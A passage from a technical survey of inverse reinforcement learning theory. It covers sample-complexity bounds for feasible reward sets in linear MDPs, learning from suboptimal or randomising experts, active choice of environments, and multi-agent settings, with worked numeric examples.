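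But the two sets are almost identical. For 1,000 states and U = 0.1, one starts at −0.1 and the other at about −0.1001. A learner that accepts an error of 0.001 in the reward can ignore s̄. In this example, it has to find s̄ only if ε is below roughly U/(2S). The same is true if the expert's loss also has a known lower limit L > 0 and there are many states. (For this case, the published formula wrongly includes θ = 1 in the inconsistent expert's set. The expert's loss under that reward is only 1/S, which is less than L.) The example doesn't settle whether imperfect experts are easy to learn from in general, but it shows that tolerating a small loss makes the set much less sensitive to a single state.

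For an optimal expert, assuming less about the environment than a linear MDP does cannot help. The families of problems with low Bellman rank or low eluder dimension, two measures of how complicated the possible value functions are, include all linear MDPs and therefore the hard example. Linear mixture MDPs, whose transition probabilities are an unknown weighted average of known models, are a separate family, for which Lazzati and colleagues sketch a similar proof. Rewards in linear mixture MDPs need not be linear, so a learner that hasn't seen the expert act in a state doesn't know which action there should have the higher value.

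### Assumptions that carry actions from one state to another

The 2024 paper tests two further assumptions, both of which require a distance between states. The first is that the features change smoothly, meaning that for any action, the features in two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. This assumption doesn't help, because the hard example already satisfies it. Each action has the same features in every state there, yet the learner still can't infer that the expert acts alike in similar states.

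The second assumption applies the same limit to the features of the actions that the expert actually chooses:

‖φ(s, πᴱ(s)) − φ(s′, πᴱ(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

This does carry information between states. Suppose that two actions with different effects in the same state always have features more than Δ apart. If the learner queries enough states that every other state is within Δ/(2L) of a queried one, then the features of the expert's action in an unqueried state are within Δ/2 of those seen in a nearby queried state. Two actions with different effects cannot both be that close, so the learner can identify the expert's action exactly.

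The number of queries is now the covering number of the state space, the number of balls of radius Δ/(2L) needed to cover it. If a state is a number between 0 and 1, with L = 1 and Δ = 0.1, ten queries per stage are enough. If a state consists of ten such numbers and the distance is the largest difference between corresponding ones, ten billion are needed. Lazzati and colleagues are not satisfied with this remedy even when the covering number is small, because it lets the learner reconstruct the expert's policy exactly only under a stronger assumption, and the learner still needs to know the policy exactly almost everywhere.

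Imitation learning, by contrast, does not need such exactness. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) analyses experts who follow a linear classifier, choosing the action with the highest score φ(s, a) · w for some fixed w. This assumption would rule out the inconsistent expert. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, list a rate of about H²d/ε trajectories for imitating such an expert.

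Their algorithm, SPOIL, makes no assumption about the expert and requires only that every policy's Q-function is linear in known features, as it is in a linear MDP. For discounted problems, about d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) expert samples are enough to find a policy that performs within ε of the expert. SPOIL alternates between finding the linear Q-function that most favours the expert's recorded actions over the learner's and shifting the learner's policy towards actions with higher values under that function.

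The comparison between the expert and the learner uses an average over the recorded states. Since Q is linear, this requires estimating only an average of d features, and one unusual state in a million changes that average by about a millionth. The S expert queries are therefore needed to estimate the exact feasible set, but not to learn from demonstrations in general.

### What a known policy makes possible

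If the learner already knows the expert's policy and which states the expert visits, S disappears from the bound. Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that needs on the order of

H⁵d × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

episodes. The assumption is plausible if the expert is a computer program that the learner can run. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Collect episodes with an existing method for reward-free exploration.
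2. Estimate the transition model at each stage by least squares, using the features of the visited state-action pairs.
3. Return every reward under which the expert's actions have the highest value in the estimated model, in all the states the expert visits.

The proof adapts the argument for the stability theorem. Given a feasible reward, it constructs a second reward that produces the same optimal Q-values under the estimated transitions. The two rewards differ only by the error in the estimated average of V at the next state. This adjustment was impossible with state-only rewards, but it works in linear MDPs because the true and estimated transitions are both linear in φ, which makes the adjusted reward linear too. The adjusted reward may exceed the usual limits, so the proof divides the distance between two rewards by a measure of their size.

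The extra factor of S in the tabular bounds came from the S free numbers in V at each stage. In a linear MDP, an optimal V has the form

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ φ(s, a) · wₕ,

so it depends on only d numbers per stage. The logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to d instead of S, and this produces the d inside the bracket.

However, the stated rate is accurate only for very small ε, because the theorem leaves out a second term in the proof, of order H⁶d^(9/2) log⁴(1/δ)/ε. For ten features, ten stages and δ = 0.05, this term is larger unless ε is below about 5 × 10⁻⁶. At ε = 0.1, the stated rate gives 1.3 billion episodes and the second term gives 25 trillion, before constants and logarithms. Lazzati and colleagues also analyse the algorithm with an older exploration method, which needs on the order of H⁶d³ log(1/δ)/ε² episodes. Like the other bounds, this one doesn't depend on S. It gives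 about 300 billion episodes in this example, so the older method has the better guarantee at ordinary accuracy despite its worse rate.

### A set that no program can list

Even with a known policy, nobody can run this algorithm as written, because it outputs a continuum of rewards. Testing candidate rewards one at a time is also impractical with a billion states, because confirming that a single reward belongs to the set requires checking a condition for every state the expert visits.

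For these reasons, Lazzati and colleagues regard the feasible set as a purely theoretical tool when the state space is large. They instead take one reward at a time and estimate how far the expert falls short of optimal under it, which requires only two expected total rewards rather than the expert's action in every state.

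## Adding information or assumptions about the expert

The bounds for US-IRL assume one optimal expert in one environment and make no use of how often the expert plays each action. An observer often has more information, such as demonstrations from weaker performers or from other environments, or a reason to believe that the expert randomises in a predictable way. This information can rule out many rewards, but it does not always reduce the number of samples needed.

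### A second expert with a known maximum loss

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) narrows the feasible set by adding demonstrations from weaker experts. A racing team, for example, can record its test drivers and juniors as well as its best professional. For each weaker expert, the learner is given a bound ξ on how far that expert's value falls below the optimal expert's in any state. A reward is feasible only if the optimal expert is optimal under it and every weaker expert stays within its bound.

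In the explicit form, a policy's shortfall from the optimum equals its expected total penalty, so the extra expert's expected total penalty must be at most ξ from every starting state. This constraint is linear in the penalties and does not restrict V. It affects only the penalties for actions that the extra expert takes and the optimal expert doesn't.

Suppose a second expert in the two-action example always plays a₁, with ξ = 0.3. Feasible rewards must now satisfy

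0 ≤ r₁(a₀) − r₁(a₁) + 0.1 · (r₂(s₊) − r₂(s₋)) ≤ 0.3.

The right-hand limit is new, and it excludes the reward that gives 0 to the optimal expert's actions and −1 to all others. It doesn't exclude the same reward scaled down so that the other actions get −0.3. If the second expert played a₁ only half the time, the limit would be 0.6, and an expert who always played a₀ would add no limit. The most informative extra experts are therefore those who behave very differently from the optimal one but lose little reward.

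The published version of *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues) gives formulas for ξ in three cases: the second expert optimises the same reward with a different discount factor, it does so under different dynamics, or its policy is close to the optimal one. These limits can be too loose to help. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so a ξ of 10 rules out no rewards. A second expert with a discount factor of 0.89 has a ξ of 1.8, but one with a discount factor of 0.8 has a ξ of 10.

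Overestimating ξ only makes the set larger, whereas underestimating it can exclude the true reward. The printed formula for similar policies can underestimate it. If the two experts' action probabilities differ by at most ε in total in each state, the formula gives ξ = ε/(1 − γ). Suppose γ = 0.9 and the optimal expert stays forever in a state that pays 1 per step, while the second expert leaves with probability 0.05 at each step for a state that pays nothing. Then ε is 0.1 and the formula gives ξ = 1, but the experts' values are 10 and 6.9, a difference of 3.1. A safe limit is ε/(2(1 − γ)²), which is 5 here. The learner would not detect the mistake, because the zero reward satisfies every upper limit and so the set is never empty.

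Knowing that an expert loses *at least* some amount does exclude the zero reward. Poiani and colleagues show that the explicit form covers this case with the inequality reversed. But this lower limit works like the minimum margin β, so a small error in the dynamics can leave the estimated set empty.

### What the extra experts cost in samples

Poiani and colleagues assume a generative model that returns an action from every expert at each query. Any PAC algorithm then needs at least on the order of

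SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

queries on some problem, which is also the rate for a single expert in discounted problems. Extra experts can shrink the set, but they don't make it easier to estimate in the worst case.

They can even make it harder, because the frequencies of their actions matter. If the second expert plays a₁ with probability q, the penalty on a₁ can be at most ξ/q. After n queries the estimate of q is typically off by about √(q/n), which moves this limit by about (ξ/q)/√(qn). Keeping the error below ε takes roughly (ξ/q)²/(qε²) queries in each state. The second lower bound has the same form:

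S · log(1/δ) · (ξ/π_min)² / (π_min ε²),

where π_min is the smallest positive probability with which an extra expert plays an action. The proof requires ξ to be smaller than π_min.

For 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first bound is about 18 million queries, ignoring constant factors. With π_min = 0.01 and ξ just below it, the second is 600,000. The second bound exceeds the first when the rarest action has probability below about one in 3,000.

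Uniform sampling matches the larger bound up to logarithmic factors when ξ is at most π_min. For larger ξ, the guarantee is weaker. With ξ = 0.5 and π_min = 0.1, it requires 25 times as many queries as the single-expert rate. Poiani and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm or analysis could avoid this increase.

### Demonstrators who are all imperfect

Kim and colleagues do without the optimal expert. For each demonstrator they take a declared limit on its loss from the start of the episode, find all the rewards that respect the limit, and intersect these sets.

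A new demonstrator shrinks the intersection exactly when, under some reward still in it, that demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than its declared limit. This can happen simply because the new demonstrator uses state-action pairs that the earlier ones did not. In this setting, rewards sum to one and totals are averages per step. Suppose earlier demonstrators have used 50 state-action pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs. The reward that gives 1/50 to each of the 50 pairs is still feasible, because the earlier demonstrators earn 0.02 under it, the most any policy can. The new demonstrator earns 0.016, so any declared limit below 0.004 excludes this reward.

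Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how much the truly optimal policy can lose under a reward that remains in the feasible set. One applies when some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The loss is then at most the weighted average of the demonstrators' declared limits plus the total difference between the mixture's visit frequencies and those of the optimal policy.

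The other guarantee needs no near-optimal demonstrator. It applies when every reward r̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than κ can be paired with a reward r′ under which that policy is optimal and some demonstrator's loss is at most κ below its limit. The optimal policy's lead over this demonstrator must also be larger under r̃ than under r′. Under r̃, the demonstrator then trails the optimal policy by more than its limit minus κ, and the optimal policy trails the best policy for r̃ by more than κ. The demonstrator's total loss therefore exceeds its limit, which rules out r̃. So the optimal policy loses at most κ under any surviving reward.

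The condition fails if the demonstrators never show the best behaviour. Suppose the best of three actions is x, but every demonstrator plays only y or z. A reward of 0.5 for y and 0.5 for z satisfies any limits, yet it makes x 0.5 worse than either. Declaring too low a limit can also exclude the true reward without any warning, because a constant reward always remains feasible and so the set is never empty.

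Both guarantees assume the demonstrators' visit frequencies are known, so they don't give a sample count. In the experiments, Kim and colleagues used 100 trajectories per demonstrator on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting shortcuts. In one test, demonstrator k knew the first k shortcuts, so the twentieth demonstrator was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The table gives the optimal policy's average loss under the learned reward.

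| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | Intersected sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | Intersected sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

These numbers also depend on how Kim and colleagues picked one reward from the intersection. They chose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the largest margin.

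They also tested the method on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

### Experts who randomise

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies the entropy-regularised expert, who values randomness, with weight β, as well as reward. The advantage of each action then equals β times the logarithm of its probability, and this equation replaces the inequality that defined the feasible set. If the expert in the two-action example has β = 0.1 and plays a₀ 95% of the time, a₀ must be better than the other action by 0.1 × log(0.95/0.05), or about 0.29.

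Because V remains free, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that any change in the weights θ would noticeably change the expert's behaviour. The second assumption rules out features that only shape the reward. Given β and the transition probabilities, the learner solves a convex problem to find weights under which the best randomised policy reproduces the expert's average features.

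With n expert trajectories, the squared error in θ is on the order of d⋆ log(1/δ)/n once n is large enough, where d⋆ is the effective dimension. The error is weighted more heavily in directions where behaviour is more sensitive to θ. If the dynamics are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct, d⋆ equals βd, and a lower bound of order βd/n matches the rate up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions, d⋆ can be larger, and it is unknown whether any efficient algorithm is optimal.

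The rate depends on β and θ, as a single decision shows. Let a₀ earn θ and a₁ earn nothing, and let p be the frequency of a₀. The learner estimates θ as β log(p/(1 − p)), with a typical squared error of β²/(np(1 − p)). If θ = 1 and β = 1, the expert plays a₀ 73% of the time, and about 500 demonstrations reduce the error in θ to 0.1. If β = 0.1, the expert plays a₁ only once in 22,000 decisions, and the same accuracy takes about 22,000 demonstrations. As β approaches zero, a₁ disappears from the data and the learner can tell only that θ is positive.

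### Why the faster rate does not contradict the lower bound

The squared error falls at a rate of 1/n, so halving the error in θ takes four times as many trajectories. The worst-case bound for the feasible set depends on accuracy in the same way, but it also includes the samples needed to learn the transition probabilities, which this learner already knows, and it covers every possible V instead of d weights.

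The example with a million states and one inconsistent choice doesn't apply either, because an entropy-regularised expert can't break ties differently in different states. If it is indifferent between two actions, it plays each of them half the time in every state, so observations from all the states help to estimate the same θ.

For policies, a rate of 1/n improves on earlier guarantees of 1/√n. Near the optimum, the entropy-regularised loss is proportional to the squared error in θ, so halving the loss takes only twice as many trajectories.

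An incorrect β only rescales the inferred reward. Doubling both the reward and β leaves the best policy unchanged, so a learner who assumes twice the true β infers a reward twice as large. Randomness with some other cause is a bigger problem. Suppose a driver picks the right gear 70% of the time on a difficult corner and 99% of the time on an easy street. With a single β for both, the learner concludes that the right gear matters more than five times as much on the street. If no weights reproduce the expert's behaviour, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights, which may not reflect what the expert wants.

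### Choosing environments to observe

Observing an entropy-regularised expert in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, but only if the learner knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the expert prefers one of two states. Its actions have no effect in one environment, and a single action has a tiny effect in the other. With exact policies, this difference is enough to determine the reward, however small it is. But the expert acts almost at random in both environments, so the true reward and its negative fit finite data about equally well. An agent trained on the negative reward avoids the state the expert prefers when placed in a new environment where actions matter.

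Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to observe the expert, from a list of environments with known dynamics. Their algorithm first cycles through the whole list. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of θ that are still uncertain. After n rounds of m trajectories each, the learned reward's worst loss in any listed environment is on the order of

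d⋆ d_U/(nm)

up to logarithmic factors, where d_U is the number of directions in θ that the listed environments can reveal. The length of the list affects only the initial cycling. Environments outside the list may depend on other directions, which adds an error that more demonstrations can't reduce.

The experiments used ten random environments with 20 states and five actions, and collected one trajectory per round. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 trajectories. The listed environments either all differed from one another by about the same amount or included both similar and unusual ones.

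| Method | Equally different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Cycling, then active choice | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Most of the gain in the left column comes from using several environments, however they are chosen. Choosing them actively helps when some are redundant. In a test with 100 mazes, choosing actively from the start took 20 trajectories to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The active method often chose mazes with no reachable goal, because an expert who wanders evenly through such a maze reveals that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

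The theorem does not cover these runs. With d_U = 20, δ = 0.05 and one trajectory per round, the proof requires more than 25,000 rounds of cycling even if every trajectory is as informative as possible. Villin and colleagues stopped cycling after a third of the budget and acknowledge that their condition is conservative. The method also requires the expert to have the same reward in every environment. If the reward differs between environments, combining the demonstrations produces a compromise that may fit none of them.

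### Several agents

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) replaces the optimal policy with a Nash equilibrium, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Rewards are feasible if no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

The rewards are more ambiguous with several agents than with one. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024, preprint) use the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. If an observer sees both hunt stag, the feasible rewards are those under which neither player gains by switching alone. The rewards for both hunting hare can take any value. Some feasible rewards make stag the better choice whatever the other player does, and others create new equilibria in which only one player hunts stag. An agent trained on such rewards may face a different strategic problem from the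 one the experts faced.

Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy regularisation so that the game has a single equilibrium and the players' action frequencies carry information. One can then infer from each player's frequencies how much better one action is than another on average, given how the other player acts, but not the reward for each combination of actions. The equilibrium is unique only if the regularisation is strong enough. Suppose both players earn 3 for hunting stag together, 1 for hunting hare together and 0 otherwise. With an entropy weight of 0.25, the game has one equilibrium in which each player hunts stag about 3% of the time and another in which both almost always do.

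The preprint's upper bound for uniform sampling grows with the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 for five players with four actions each. For two randomising players, the bound also grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability either player gives to any action. At Δ = 0.1, this factor is 10,000. Freihaut and Ramponi give no lower bound, so the fourth power may come from their analysis rather than the problem itself.
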